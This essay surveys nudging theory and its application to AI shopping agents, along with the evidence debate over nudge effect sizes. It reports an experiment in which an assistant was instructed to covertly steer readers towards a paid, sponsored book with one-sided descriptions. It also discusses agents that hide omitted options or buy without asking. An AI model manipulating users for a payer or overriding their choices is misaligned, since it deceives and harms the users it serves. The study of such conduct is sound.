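# Nudging by Autonomous AI Agents, and How It Differs from Persuasion and Manipulation

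## Choice architecture and AI agents: the background

Choice architecture is the way options are arranged, described and timed when someone has to choose. The person or system that sets it is a choice architect. A nudge is, roughly, a change in choice architecture that shifts behaviour predictably without forbidding anything or altering prices by much. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised these terms in 2008. Their examples were cafeteria counters, benefit forms and ballot papers, which look much the same to everyone who uses them. Companies now offer AI agents, programs that search, recommend and buy on a person's behalf. These agents are also choice architects, and they can rearrange the options for each user in each conversation.

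### A book bought through a chat assistant

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) describes an experiment in which 2,012 frequent e-book readers looked for something new to read. About 1,600 of them talked to a chat assistant, and the rest used an ordinary search page. The set-up makes it easy to see how much someone else has to decide before the reader chooses anything.

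Search software determined which of the catalogue's 5,495 titles a reader saw. When a reader asked for something, the assistant sent a query to the catalogue, and the software turned the query and each book's details into lists of numbers, compared them, and returned the five closest matches. The reader could see other books only by asking again. The five books appeared in a carousel that the reader swiped through, and the software picked one of them at random as "sponsored". In one version of the experiment, that book moved to the front and kept its original description, so only the order changed. In another, the assistant also had instructions to steer the reader towards the sponsored book, so the wording changed too. The assistant described that book warmly and at length, and attached caveats to the others.

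The experiment left out the default, which is the option a person gets by doing nothing. A real shop has to choose one. Its software can leave the basket empty, or it can add the top title and order it on Friday unless the reader objects.

None of this alters the price of any book or a single word inside it.

### Why presentation should not matter, and does

In the textbook account of choice, a person has a stable ranking of the options, which economists write as a utility function *u*. From a set of options *S*, the person picks the *x* with the highest *u*(*x*). The formula does not include the position of *x* on the screen, and the other options in *S* matter only because one of them might have a higher utility. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) states that standard rational-choice models assume that the evaluation of a product is independent of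 the alternatives around it. Under these models, a reader who prefers the history of Venice to the thriller should prefer it at either end of the carousel.

In *Libertarian Paternalism*, Thaler and Sunstein (2003) argue that defaults would have little effect in a fully rational world, at least when the stakes are high. The reservation about stakes is fair, since a rational person might keep a dull ringtone to save the minute it takes to change it. It is much harder to explain why the same person would forgo years of retirement savings because they hadn't filled out a form.

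Defaults can change what people choose. Many American employers offer a savings plan known as a 401(k), which new employees usually have to fill in a form to join. Under automatic enrolment, they are in the plan unless they opt out. Thaler and Sunstein cite a study by Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea in which automatic enrolment raised initial participation from 49% to 86%. Wording also affects choices. *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (Sunstein and Thaler, 2003), a longer article for lawyers, describes patients who are considering a risky procedure. They agree to it far more often when told that 90% of patients are alive after five years than when told that 10% are dead. Doctors are vulnerable to the same effect.

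People's choice of an option can also depend on what else is offered. Guo and colleagues retell the story of Williams-Sonoma, a kitchenware retailer that sold more of its existing bread-maker after adding a larger, more expensive one. This is one retailer's sales record with no comparison group, but research on "decoy" options also suggests that adding an option can increase sales of an existing one.

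Behavioural economics starts from such findings. Thaler and Sunstein's *Nudge* (2008) distinguishes Econs, the imaginary people of economics textbooks, from Humans, who are real people. An Econ's forecasts can be wrong, but not in a direction that somebody else could have predicted, whereas Humans err predictably. A tax on sweets makes both buy fewer, but moving the sweets to a lower shelf changes only what Humans buy. Choice architects rely on this predictability, because random mistakes would give them no way to influence choices.

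*Nudge* explains why a shelf would make a difference by distinguishing between an Automatic System of thought, which is fast, effortless and largely unconscious, and a Reflective System, which is slow, effortful and self-aware. Psychologists often call them System 1 and System 2. In a standard demonstration, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but arithmetic shows that it costs 5.

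The two-system picture is a simplification, and it is best to treat the systems as labels for two clusters of features that do not always occur together. A chess master's glance at a board is fast and effortless, but it is also accurate because of years of deliberate study. Defaults are also hard to classify. Thaler and Sunstein suggest that people may stick with them out of inertia, or because employees assume that someone chose the default after thinking about what suits most people. The second explanation involves reasoning, possibly quite sensible reasoning.

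### The cafeteria

The best-known example in this literature is a cafeteria whose director notices that customers take more of whatever comes early in the line. In the short 2003 paper, she can arrange the food to make customers better off, at random, or to make them as obese as possible. The law article adds the option of giving customers what they would choose on their own. In the 2008 version, she is named Carolyn and provides food for a school system, and her friends also suggest favouring the suppliers who offer the biggest bribes or simply maximising profit.

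Carolyn is fictional, as *Nudge* explains a page or two later, so the claim that she could change consumption of many foods by as much as 25% is part of the story rather than a measurement. The story supports the argument that the food has to go in some order and that each apparently neutral policy has a problem. Random placement means that children at some schools eat worse than children at others for no reason. Copying what the children would choose on their own is hard because, if they tend to take what comes first, there may be no fact about what they would choose until somebody has set the order. Sunstein and Thaler limit this last point to areas where people lack firm preferences, so it presumably doesn't apply to a child who hates carrots.

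Almost the same argument applies to the chat assistant. Some book must come first in a carousel, and the company that runs the assistant can choose the book that suits the reader best, a random one, the one it guesses the reader would have found alone, or the one whose publisher paid.

Thaler and Sunstein use the cafeteria example to derive libertarian paternalism, the view that institutions may steer people towards what is better for them if they stay free to choose otherwise. The view is libertarian because people can opt out, and paternalist because it aims to make them better off. In their short 2003 paper, "better off" is to be "measured as objectively as possible", whereas in *Nudge* (2008) the choosers are to be better off "as judged by themselves". An employer who steers a contented spender into a savings plan might meet the first standard but not the second. *Nudge* also spells out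 the libertarian condition more fully, requiring that choices not be "blocked, fenced off, or significantly burdened". It presents the freedom to refuse as the best safeguard against an incompetent or corrupt planner, though critics doubt that this safeguard is enough.

### Agents, assistance and delegation

Carolyn arranges the counter once, and then the children walk past it. Software that talks to people works differently, and explaining how requires three technical terms. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what text comes next, which lets it answer questions and write descriptions. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the company running a service gives the model before the user's first message, usually out of the user's sight. Reinforcement learning is a training method in which a program tries actions, receives a score for the results,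 and adjusts so that high-scoring actions become more likely.

In the book experiment, changing the instructions was enough to turn a neutral assistant into a promoter. A company that scored its assistant on sales during training could conceivably get the same result without writing such instructions.

An autonomous AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over several steps, choosing its own actions with little human direction. Today's agents usually run on a language model. An agent asked to buy a coffee machine for under $200 runs a search, reads the results, opens a page, compares options, and continues until it buys something or gives up. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a page of live data from a company that screens orders for online merchants, describes agents filling the cart, entering the shipping and payment details, and checking out.

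Users hand over varying amounts of this to the agent, and the main distinction is who picks the product. In assistance, the agent presents or recommends options and the user chooses, while in delegation the agent chooses, with or without the user's final approval. Guo and colleagues classify Amazon's Rufus and ChatGPT's shopping research as assistance. Meta's Muse, which can research products and then buy them with the user's approval, is an example of delegation. Amazon's Alexa for Shopping does both, since it recommends and compares products but also builds carts and handles routine purchases.

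The difference matters because choice architecture affects whoever compares the options. Guo and colleagues show this with a mathematical model of three products. A is the best and most expensive, B is in the middle, and C is cheap. A shopper who sees only A and C buys A. An assistant then shows her the two products that are best for her, A and B, correctly ranked. Compared with B, A's higher price stands out more than its advantage in quality, which is smaller than it was over C, so she switches to B. She can end up worse off than before, even though the assistant made no mistake and A has become cheaper. An agent that could choose for her would have bought A. The result assumes that shoppers give too much weight to whatever stands out and, more generously, that the software knows exactly how much each shopper values quality.

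This model assumes a faithful agent, so it leaves out a drawback of delegation. Candelon, Andres and Manchon (2026), in *AI agents are deciding who captures the value*, point out that people searching Amazon see sponsored listings, labeled in small type, and can scroll past them. An agent returns a short list with a sentence of explanation. The user does not see what the agent left out and cannot tell whether the ranking reflects quality or a payment.

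### How widely people use them

At the end of 2026, people commonly use AI to help them shop but rarely let it buy for them. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, while 23% trust it to handle transactions for them. Sales data show the same gap. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that on Cyber Monday, the major online sales day on the Monday after Thanksgiving, visits to American retail sites through links from AI tools rose 91% from the year before and ended in a purchase 72% more often than other visits. The AI may not account for all of that difference, since people who click through from a chat may have already decided to buy.

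Orders that agents complete themselves have grown much faster, from almost nothing. Forter counted 197 times as many in the week of Thanksgiving as in the peak season of 2025. They averaged $218, against $98 for direct purchases. But agents still made only 0.4% of transactions and 0.2% of sales by value, according to Forter data in Huxiu's *美国黑五消费* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site. These figures probably cover different sets of merchants, because if agents placed 0.4% of orders and each was worth twice the usual, they would account for nearly 1% of sales by value.

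The payment company Stripe saw even less. Landymore (2026), in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*, reports $20 million in agent orders through Stripe from Black Friday to Cyber Monday, compared with $40 billion in total payments over the same days a year earlier. Much of the activity comes from a single new product, Muse. It had been out for less than three months, and Huxiu reports that it accounted for 47% of agent orders on Forter's network over the latest 90 days.

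Huxiu also gives a reason for caution in drawing conclusions from the small shares. Shopping consists of deciding what to buy and then paying for it, and paying was already easy. AI may have changed a good deal about how people decide, even though they still complete the purchase themselves.

Shopping is also the easiest use of agents to count, because merchants and payment companies log every order. Conversations about medical treatment or pension funds leave no such record, so a Cyber Monday total doesn't show how much people use agents for health or personal finance. Thaler and Sunstein took most of their examples from these areas and from food, and thought people most needed help there because they have little experience and get feedback slowly.

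### Nudging, persuasion and manipulation

People use the terms "nudging", "persuasion" and "manipulation" loosely, though they mean different things. Salvi and colleagues describe the same instruction to their assistant as telling it to "nudge" readers and as telling it to persuade them, then discuss the outcome as manipulation. Nudging works by arranging the options. Rational persuasion offers a person what the speaker takes to be good reasons. Manipulation interferes with the way a person responds to reasons, though philosophers disagree about how to define it. Coercion uses force or threats to leave a person no acceptable alternative, as an assistant would if it locked a reader's files until the reader bought the book. Cases short of coercion can be hard to classify. A line such as "readers with your taste finished this in a weekend", placed above the first book in the carousel, could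 plausibly count as nudging, persuasion or manipulation.

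## What counts as a nudge

Thaler and Sunstein give two definitions of a nudge, and whether the line "readers with your taste finished this in a weekend" counts as one depends on which is used. Under the first, which we call the freedom test, a nudge is any aspect of the choice architecture that changes behaviour predictably without forbidding options or significantly changing people's economic incentives. It must also be "easy and cheap to avoid", so putting fruit at eye level qualifies and banning junk food does not. Under the second, which we call the Econ test, a nudge is any factor that significantly alters the behaviour of Humans but that perfectly rational Econs would ignore.

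The Econ test differs from the freedom test, although Thaler and Sunstein introduce it with the words "in accordance with our definition", as if it restated the freedom test. Barton and Grüne-Yanoff (2015), in *From Libertarian Paternalism to Nudging—and Beyond*, describe a sign informing people that a river is dangerous to swim in. The sign keeps some people out of the water, but anyone can still swim, so it passes the freedom test. It fails the Econ test because an Econ who hadn't known about the danger would also respond to the information by staying out.

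An intervention can also pass the Econ test but fail the freedom test. In *The Definition of Nudge and Libertarian Paternalism*, Hansen (2016) imagines a shop selling a $400 laptop with 300 GB of storage and a $300 laptop with 200 GB. The shop then adds a $450 laptop with 250 GB. Nobody has a reason to buy it, since the $400 laptop is cheaper and has more storage, but it makes the $400 laptop look better, so more people choose that one. If the shop later withdraws this decoy, some customers switch back to the $300 laptop. The withdrawal passes the Econ test because an Econ would ignore it, but on a strict reading it fails the freedom test because customers have one fewer laptop to choose from.

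A text message reminding someone of tomorrow's dental appointment passes both tests. An Econ has a perfect memory and never needs reminding. For Hansen, the nudge is the way the message brings the appointment to mind. If the message also gives a new time, that part is information, which an Econ would want to read.

### Attempts at repair

Sunstein has since moved towards the freedom test alone. *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* (Hausman, 2022) quotes a 2015 passage in which he counts reminders, warnings, satnavs and defaults as nudges, because they steer people but let them go their own way. Barton and Grüne-Yanoff accept this broad definition and sort nudges by how they work. Some trigger a heuristic, a quick rule of judgement that relies on a few cues. Others, such as a compulsory cooling-off period before a purchase, block a heuristic. A third kind, such as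 the river sign, only informs. This distinction is useful because nearly all the ethical objections concern nudges that trigger heuristics.

Hausman thinks the broad definition covers too many kinds of influence for anyone to say anything general about them. It would include both slipping Valium into a rich, stingy uncle's dinner before asking him for a loan and offering voters a course in decision theory. He prefers to call all influence short of coercion "steering" and to keep "nudging" for changes to the circumstances in which someone chooses. This narrower definition seems to exclude the Valium, because it changes the uncle rather than his circumstances.

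Hausman and Brynn Welch had proposed a narrower definition in 2010, which *Rethinking nudge* (Mongin and Cozic, 2018) quotes and compares with other definitions. On a literal reading of the freedom test, the threat of an electric shock could count as a nudge because it is not an *economic* incentive. Hausman and Welch therefore exclude anything that appreciably increases the time, trouble or social disapproval an option involves. They add that people need nudges because they decide badly in certain ways, and that a nudge has to exploit those same weaknesses. This second requirement excludes the river sign and the course in decision theory, but keeps the cafeteria counter.

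Hansen rebuilds the definition of a nudge around the Econ test. He defines a nudge as an attempt to influence people's judgement, choice or behaviour in a predictable way. The attempt is possible because cognitive limits, biases, routines and habits keep people from acting rationally in their own declared interests, and it works by using those same limits, biases, routines and habits. Withdrawing the laptop decoy is therefore a nudge. If Homer simply prefers sandwiches to cake, putting out sandwiches to keep him off the cake is not a nudge, because an Econ with his tastes would switch too.

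A nudge can involve money. Suppose a researcher with $500 wants 500 people to fill in a survey. She can pay each of them a dollar or give each a ticket in a draw for an iPad. Hansen treats the two offers as equal in expected value, but more people respond to the ticket because they overrate small chances. Under his definition, the lottery is the nudge and the money is an ordinary incentive. More strangely, the definition counts persuading someone with a fallacy as a nudge, but not persuading them with a sound argument. It also requires an attempt to influence someone, so nobody can nudge by accident.

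The drawback is that one must know why an influence works before one can classify it. *A review of nudges* (Congiu and Moscati, 2021) discusses a five-cent tax on disposable shopping bags that almost halved demand, while a five-cent bonus for using reusable bags had no significant effect. Because the sums are the same, money alone can't explain the difference. But an Econ, a perfectly rational agent, would also take the tax into account. Hansen's definition still covers the tax because a bias explains at least part of its effect.

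Congiu and Moscati similarly find it hard to classify the message "Most of your peers have successfully quit smoking". It may give smokers evidence that quitting is feasible or pressure them to conform. The line above the book is ambiguous in the same way, since an Econ would be interested to learn that readers with similar taste had read it quickly. Defaults are ambiguous too. They are nudges in Hansen's sense when they work through inertia, but closer to information when people take them as advice.

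Mongin and Cozic doubt that all the listed biases are failures of rationality. They think only framing effects and inconsistency over time, such as resolving to save next year and then not doing it, clearly are. They also find three separate ideas in *Nudge*: interfering very little with the conditions of choice, using failures of rationality, and counteracting those failures. None of these entails another. A vaccination campaign that advertises the success rate instead of the failure rate uses framing without making anyone less susceptible to it, and an information campaign can correct people's errors without exploiting any. Hausman and Welch's definition requires all three, but Mongin and Cozic recommend studying each separately.

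Researchers still disagree about what counts as a nudge. *A Better Nudge Definition for Behavioral Public Policy* (Tor, 2026) defines nudges by mechanism alone, as interventions that appear primarily to use behavioural processes, whatever their goal. This definition excludes ordinary disclosure of information and "sin" taxes. *Clarifying by declassifying* (Oliver, 2025) proposes removing the buzzwords from the field altogether, because advocates have stretched "nudge" far beyond its original meaning.

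### Nudges for whose benefit?

Congiu and Moscati distinguish pro-self, pro-social and commercial nudges. A default that enrols employees in a pension plan is pro-self, because it is meant to help those employees. Telling households that their neighbours use less energy is pro-social, and so is steering shoppers towards greener products. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) studies the steering of shoppers and notes that other researchers might call the same device a "persuasive cue". The laptop decoy is commercial, if it counts as a nudge at all, because it mainly benefits the shop.

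Some definitions exclude the decoy. *Digital Nudging with Recommender Systems* (2020), a survey of research on recommendation software, draws on libertarian paternalism to define nudging as always being for people's benefit. Hansen considers and rejects a definition tied to people's own interests. He notes that Thaler signs copies of *Nudge* with "nudge for good", which would be redundant if all nudges were good.

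There is a practical reason to prefer Hansen's definition, which requires neither good intentions nor good results. If Carolyn, the cafeteria director, moves the carrots to the front because they earn her more than chips, the counter looks the same as it would if she cared about the children's health, and the children eat the same lunch. A definition that requires good intentions would make the same counter a nudge in one school but not in another, depending on the director's motives. If a nudge had to have good results, "nudges leave people better off" would be true by definition, so no experiment could count against it.

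Congiu and Moscati propose a compromise in which an intervention is not a nudge if it benefits only the nudger. Under this definition, a retailer can nudge customers toward an expensive but efficient refrigerator, because the sale earns the retailer more but also cuts the customers' electricity bills. They concede that the condition is not always easy to apply, and it also seems to exclude very little, since even a customer swayed by a decoy gets a decent laptop. The neutral definition is more workable for commercial software, because an experimenter can measure how many readers choose a sponsored book without first deciding whether it was good for them.

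### Sludge and dark patterns

If "nudge" is defined neutrally, the harmful cases need another name. Thaler's editorial *Nudge, not sludge* (2018) uses "sludge" for "nudging for evil". In Quartz's *Sludge takes nudge theory to new manipulative levels*, he gives it two features: "Friction and bad intentions". Sunstein uses the word to mean only friction. According to Newall's *What is sludge?* (2022), Sunstein's examples are long forms, queues, and subscriptions that people can start online but must cancel by letter. Sludge in this sense can occasionally be good, such as when a delay stops somebody from acting on impulse. Thaler's usage is broader in another way, because it includes Bernie Madoff's Ponzi scheme.

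*Sludge and transaction costs* (Shahab and Lades, 2021) distinguishes sludge, which makes good decisions harder, from dark nudging, which makes bad decisions easier. Newall describes a case of dark nudging. Gambling sites let customers cap their own monthly deposits, but some offer a menu of suggested limits that runs up to £100,000. The menu adds no friction, but when the Behavioural Insights Team, which the British government set up to apply this kind of research, replaced it with an empty box, the average limit people set fell by 40%.

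Newall would call that sludge too, because he wants the word to cover every technique that leaves people worse off by their own standards. The narrower sense is easier to measure, because people can count the clicks, forms and minutes. In *Sludge audits* (2022), Sunstein proposes that companies and public bodies measure sludge regularly, partly because it can hurt the most vulnerable people most.

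Dark patterns are deceptive features of website design that lure people towards options they would not want. Newall's examples are a pre-ticked box that signs a customer up for a mailing list and a notice that a hotel is filling up fast. The box works the same way as a pension default, except that few people want the emails. The box is in plain sight and the hotel notice may be accurate, so "deceptive" doesn't fit every example equally well. Some dark patterns are nudges in Hansen's sense, and others, such as a cancellation page that takes ten clicks to find, are sludge.

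### Six things an agent might do

The table applies the freedom test and the Econ test to six actions an AI agent might take. "Passes" means the action counts as a nudge.

| Action | Freedom test | Econ test | Is opting out easy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests a driving route | Passes | Fails if the route is news to the driver | Yes |
| Times a reminder | Passes | Passes | Yes, unless the reminders keep coming |
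| Puts a sponsored book first of five | Passes | Passes | Yes, for someone who suspects it |
| Shows three books out of 5,000 | Disputed | Depends on what is missing | Refusing is easy, finding the rest is hard |
| Fills the basket in advance | Passes if buying still takes a click | Passes unless the user takes it as advice | Yes, if the items are easy to see and remove |
| Buys without asking | Fails | Does not apply, as the user makes no choice | No |

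Thaler uses the satnav as an example of a nudge. The driver picks a destination, the app offers routes, and the driver can ignore them. But an Econ, a perfectly rational agent, would also follow the directions in an unfamiliar town, so by Hansen's definition the app mostly informs rather than nudges. If two routes take equally long and drivers choose whichever one the app highlights, the highlighting is a nudge.

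The timing of a reminder is part of the choice architecture. An Econ who already knows she is low on coffee would not care whether the message came at seven in the morning or three in the afternoon. One message is easy to delete, but if it comes every day and the user has to search three menus to turn it off, that difficulty is sludge.

In one version of the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, only the sponsored book's position changed. An Econ would ignore the position as long as looking at the other books took almost no effort, and in a carousel of five they are a swipe away. Barton and Grüne-Yanoff point out, however, that an easy way out is not enough for people to avoid a nudge. People also have to know that the nudge is there and have enough attention and self-control to resist it. Here they would have to suspect that somebody paid for first place, which is harder than swiping.

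The shortlist is the most difficult case. *The autonomous choice architect* (Mills and Sætra, 2022) describes Facebook's News Feed, which showed each user about 300 of some 1,500 possible posts a day. The paper treats this as nudging because Facebook banned nothing and users could still visit a page to see what the feed had left out. But it also says that choice architects, as traditionally understood, cannot reduce the number of options. Both claims can hold only if "options" means everything that exists, whether or not anyone sees it. Mongin and Cozic read the freedom test in roughly this way. They allow no reduction in options, but they count the options that physically exist, not the ones people perceive. By that count, a shortlist of three books removes no options, because the other 4,997 are still in the catalogue.

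This reading understates how much the shortlist restricts choice. A reader can't choose a book she has never heard of, and at three per list she would need 1,667 lists to see them all. Amazon's Shop Direct, which helps shoppers find goods from outside sellers, has more than 100 million products, according to Guo and colleagues. Hausman and Welch's clause about time and trouble accounts for this better, because a hidden book takes more of both to get. On Hansen's definition, leaving out titles she would never have picked could be a nudge, but leaving out the one she would have liked best would not be, because it removes a relevant option and would change an Econ's choice as well.

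However, a reader who asks an agent for help with a catalogue of 5,000 books is asking it to shorten the list, so it makes more sense to ask how hard the omitted books are to reach. Barton and Grüne-Yanoff cite a test from the philosopher Yashar Saghai, on which an influence leaves a person in control if she could easily avoid doing what it encourages when she doesn't want to do it. The shortlist passes because she can turn down all three books, but doing so doesn't give her access to the others. If she can use a search box, or if the agent will leave out sponsored titles on request, she can still reach the rest of the catalogue and the shortlist is plausibly a nudge. If the agent is the only way into the catalogue and won't reveal what it dropped, the omission works much like a ban on those books.

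A shopping basket that an agent fills in advance is a default. If the user still has to press "buy", she isn't charged for doing nothing, and the nudge is that she has to remove items she doesn't want instead of adding the ones she does. That is easy with three items on the screen, but an extra jar of coffee is harder to spot among forty groceries. If the order goes through on Friday unless she objects, doing nothing costs her money, and she can stop the purchase only if she sees the notice in time.

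An agent that buys something without being asked goes beyond nudging, because it replaces the user's choice with its own. She may be able to send the goods back, but returning a parcel and waiting for the refund is not "easy and cheap" avoidance. But if she agreed months ago to regular deliveries of coffee, she has already made the choice. Each new delivery is then a default, and how easily she can avoid it depends on the cancellation page.

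## How choice architecture changes decisions, and by how much

Defaults, such as the regular coffee delivery, tend to change people's choices more than other nudges do. People stick with them partly to save effort and partly because they take them as advice. Psychologists also point to loss aversion, the tendency to mind losing something more than one would have enjoyed gaining it. A customer who already thinks of Friday's coffee as hers feels that she would lose something by cancelling.

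### Defaults

All three explanations fit the jump in pension plan membership that Madrian and Shea found under automatic enrolment. But people who join a plan may still save little. A later study by Beshears and colleagues found that automatic enrolment had a significant but small effect on the amount employees saved in their first four years, according to *Are behavioral economics interventions effective in increasing colorectal cancer screening uptake*, a review that also discusses how long nudges last. In 2024 James Choi, David Laibson and colleagues examined nine American plans and estimated that automatic enrolment raises long-run saving by only about 0.6% of income, after accounting for people who change jobs and often withdraw the money when they leave.

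Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi designed the Save More Tomorrow programme with loss aversion in mind. Employees commit part of their future pay rises to their pensions, so their take-home pay need not fall. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) reports that participants' average saving rate rose from 3.5% to 13.6% of pay. But these employees had agreed to the plan and may have been keener to save than their colleagues.

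Mertens and colleagues also cite a comparison of organ donation in European countries. The share of people registered as donors was nearly 60 percentage points higher where the law presumes consent than where people have to sign up. But the countries differ in other ways too, and those that presume consent count everyone who did nothing as a donor. The comparison does not measure how many families agree to a donation or how many transplants take place.

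Even defaults do not work everywhere. The review *Generalizability of choice architecture interventions* (Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that tested one default on 11 groups of participants. The default had a significant effect in 10 of them, but the largest effect was more than four times the smallest. In a wider set of default studies, 17% found no effect and 3.5% found that the default made people less likely to choose the preselected option.

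### Framing, order, norms, reminders and friction

Framing directs attention to one side of a fact. In 1982 Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked people to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Surgery gave better odds of surviving five years, but ten in a hundred patients died during or soon after the operation. When the figures described how many patients lived, 18% of people chose radiation, compared with 44% when the same results were described as deaths. Loss aversion is a plausible explanation here too, since people react more strongly to ten deaths than to 90 survivors.

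Framing can apply to the task as well as to the facts. Chandrashekar and Fillon (2024) note in *Framing the Default* that people asked to reject one of two options do not always keep the one they would have chosen.

Order and salience (how much an option stands out) affect which options people notice and seriously consider. The two are hard to separate in practice. *Meaningless Means #1* (Joe, Leif and Uri, 2022), a post on the research-methods blog Data Colada, describes an experiment in which 750 people imagined dinner with a friend and chose from a menu of eight dishes, two of them vegetarian. Fewer people chose a vegetarian dish when the menu listed both in a section of their own. The researchers suspected that meat-eaters skip the section because of its heading. But the change also moved both dishes to the end of the menu, and one of them had originally come first. The effect still appeared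 in a later experiment that varied the order, so position alone can't explain it.

Social norms work partly because people learn from them what is normal when they are unsure what to do. The economist Hunt Allcott studied more than 600,000 American households, some of which received regular letters comparing their energy use with that of similar neighbours. Mertens and colleagues report that the letters cut consumption by an average of 2%, about as much as a short-term price rise of 11 to 20%. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 article on self-regulation, reports that the effect fades by 10 to 20% a year after the letters stop. Some of the reduction may have become habit.

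Reminders help people who intend to do something but forget or don't get round to it. Text messages have helped people turn up for court dates, for example. Reminders help less when people remember but would rather do something else. In a trial that Data Colada discusses, 46 teenagers wore sleep monitors, and some received two texts a day telling them when to dim the lights and get into bed. The texts had no detectable effect on sleep overall. The researchers found an increase in sleep only among the 20 white students, which could easily be chance, because researchers who check several subgroups will often find one that seems to respond.

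Friction, the effort a choice requires, can affect decisions even in small amounts. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* cites an analysis of healthy-eating studies in which making healthy food easier to reach worked better than nutrition labels or attractive graphics. But removing friction can backfire. Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues describe a trial in which some patients received a letter with a pre-booked colonoscopy appointment. Their attendance was 22% lower than that of patients who had to make their own appointment. Perhaps booking it themselves made people feel committed, or the assigned times were inconvenient. The review classes the pre-booked appointment as a default, although a patient who does nothing still doesn't get a colonoscopy.

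The evidence that all these effects come from nudges acting on fast, automatic thinking is weaker than the popularity of that explanation among researchers suggests. *Emotion Beyond Bias* cites research in which nudges worked equally well whether people decided automatically or deliberately. Their effect depended on whether people already wanted the option.

### The dispute over the average

Mertens and colleagues combined more than 440 effects from over 200 papers in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. To put different outcomes on one scale, they used Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between the average results of two groups divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary:

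*d* = (average with the nudge − average without it) / standard deviation

"The Effectiveness of Nudging", a 2022 meta-analysis, first reported an average effect size (Cohen's *d*) of 0.45, later corrected to 0.43. If the outcome follows a bell curve, a *d* of 0.43 means that the average nudged person scores higher than about two thirds of those who were not nudged.

The main reason to doubt this number is publication bias. Researchers and journals are less likely to publish a study that finds nothing, so the published studies overstate the effect. The results of small studies vary widely by chance, and if journals published all of them, they would fall roughly evenly on both sides of the true effect. Mertens and colleagues found too many small studies with large positive results, which is a sign of publication bias. They calculated that a moderate bias would reduce the average to 0.31 and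 a severe one to 0.08. They thought the evidence only partly supported the severe case, and kept the uncorrected figure as their main result.

Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, considered the bias severe and reanalysed the same data using two kinds of correction. One estimates how much less likely a study is to be published if its result is not significant. The other plots effects against their margins of error and estimates what a perfectly precise study would find. The researchers combined the two, giving more weight to models that predicted the data better, and the average effect fell to 0.04.

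| Type of nudge | *d* before correction | *d* after correction | Corrected, using each study's most precise result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information, such as labels and norms | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Structure, such as defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

Maier and colleagues found evidence that the average effect is zero for information and assistance. The corrected estimate for structure could be anywhere from 0 to 0.43, so the data don't settle whether structure has an average effect. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) reports averages of −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08 from three other corrections applied to the same studies.

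In the Data Colada post, Joe and colleagues object to both the original average and the corrected ones. The largest food effect in the collection, a *d* of 3.08, came from a cafeteria where people ate more pasta when they were served portions 50% larger. Barbara Rolls, who worked on that study, told them that it had nothing to do with nudging. The smallest food effect, −0.24, came from a study of a vegetarian menu. The average of the two is 1.42, which describes neither study and would not help anyone plan a third. Joe and colleagues also argue that some of the bias may lower the average, because researchers may not bother to test a default whose effect is obvious.

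This is a good objection to the headline number but a weaker one to pooling studies at all, as the trial of bedtime texts illustrates. Mertens and colleagues included only the result for the 20 white students, a *d* of 1.18. In a *Rejoinder* on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, Maier and colleagues compare this result to a restaurant with five stars from two reviews, whose true rating is probably closer to the average for all restaurants. When they adjusted the bedtime-text estimate on the same logic, it fell from 1.18 to 0.07. They also concede that "No Overall Evidence" would have been a better title for their article, since an average near zero doesn't show that every nudge fails. They estimate that 21.5% of the effects in the academic studies are still larger than 0.3 after correction.

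Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?*, a reanalysis from September 2026, points out that the correction models assume the true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. If the centre of that curve is near zero, almost half of all nudges must backfire. Yet 91% of the observed effects are positive, so the models imply that a great many negative results went unpublished. Another possibility is that most nudges do very little, a few do a lot, and not many backfire. The data alone are not enough to show which explanation is right.

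Replication Index then estimates that the positive effects average 0.37 after correction. This does not conflict with the 0.04 estimate, because it leaves out the failures. If effects followed a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, the positive ones alone would average 0.4.

Two further reanalyses suggest that correcting for publication bias is not simple. *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?* (2026) estimates that p-hacking, which means trying out analyses until one gives a significant result, offset 54% of the publication bias in the nudge data. P-hacking can reduce the bias, contrary to what most people would expect, if it gets small effects published that otherwise would not have been. A second-order meta-analysis by Hu and colleagues (2025), which pools other meta-analyses, covers 1,638 studies and about 30 million people. *Emotion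 Beyond Bias* reports that its average effect was 0.27, and 0.29 after one type of correction, but 0.004 after another that adjusts for the inflated results of small studies. Hu and colleagues warn that such adjustments can overcorrect, and only three of the reviews they pooled had plans registered in advance.

Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues pooled more evidence in 2025, from 269 meta-analyses of nudges, incentives and other ways of changing behaviour. The average effect fell from 0.173 to 0.063 after correction. Since the pool included incentives, a low average is apparently not unique to nudges.

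### What happened in government trials

To include unpublished studies, DellaVigna and Linos (2020), in *RCTs to Scale*, obtained every trial that two American "nudge units" (teams that use behavioural research to improve government services) had run from 2015 to mid-2019. One unit worked mainly with cities and the other with federal agencies. Excluding trials that lacked a proper control group, used financial incentives or measured something other than a yes-or-no outcome left 126 trials with more than 23 million people. A typical nudge was a letter, postcard or email that simplified a message, reminded people of something or told them what others did.

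These nudges raised the share of people who did what the government wanted by an average of 1.4 percentage points, from a base of about 17%. The average increase in a comparison set of 26 published papers was 8.7 points.

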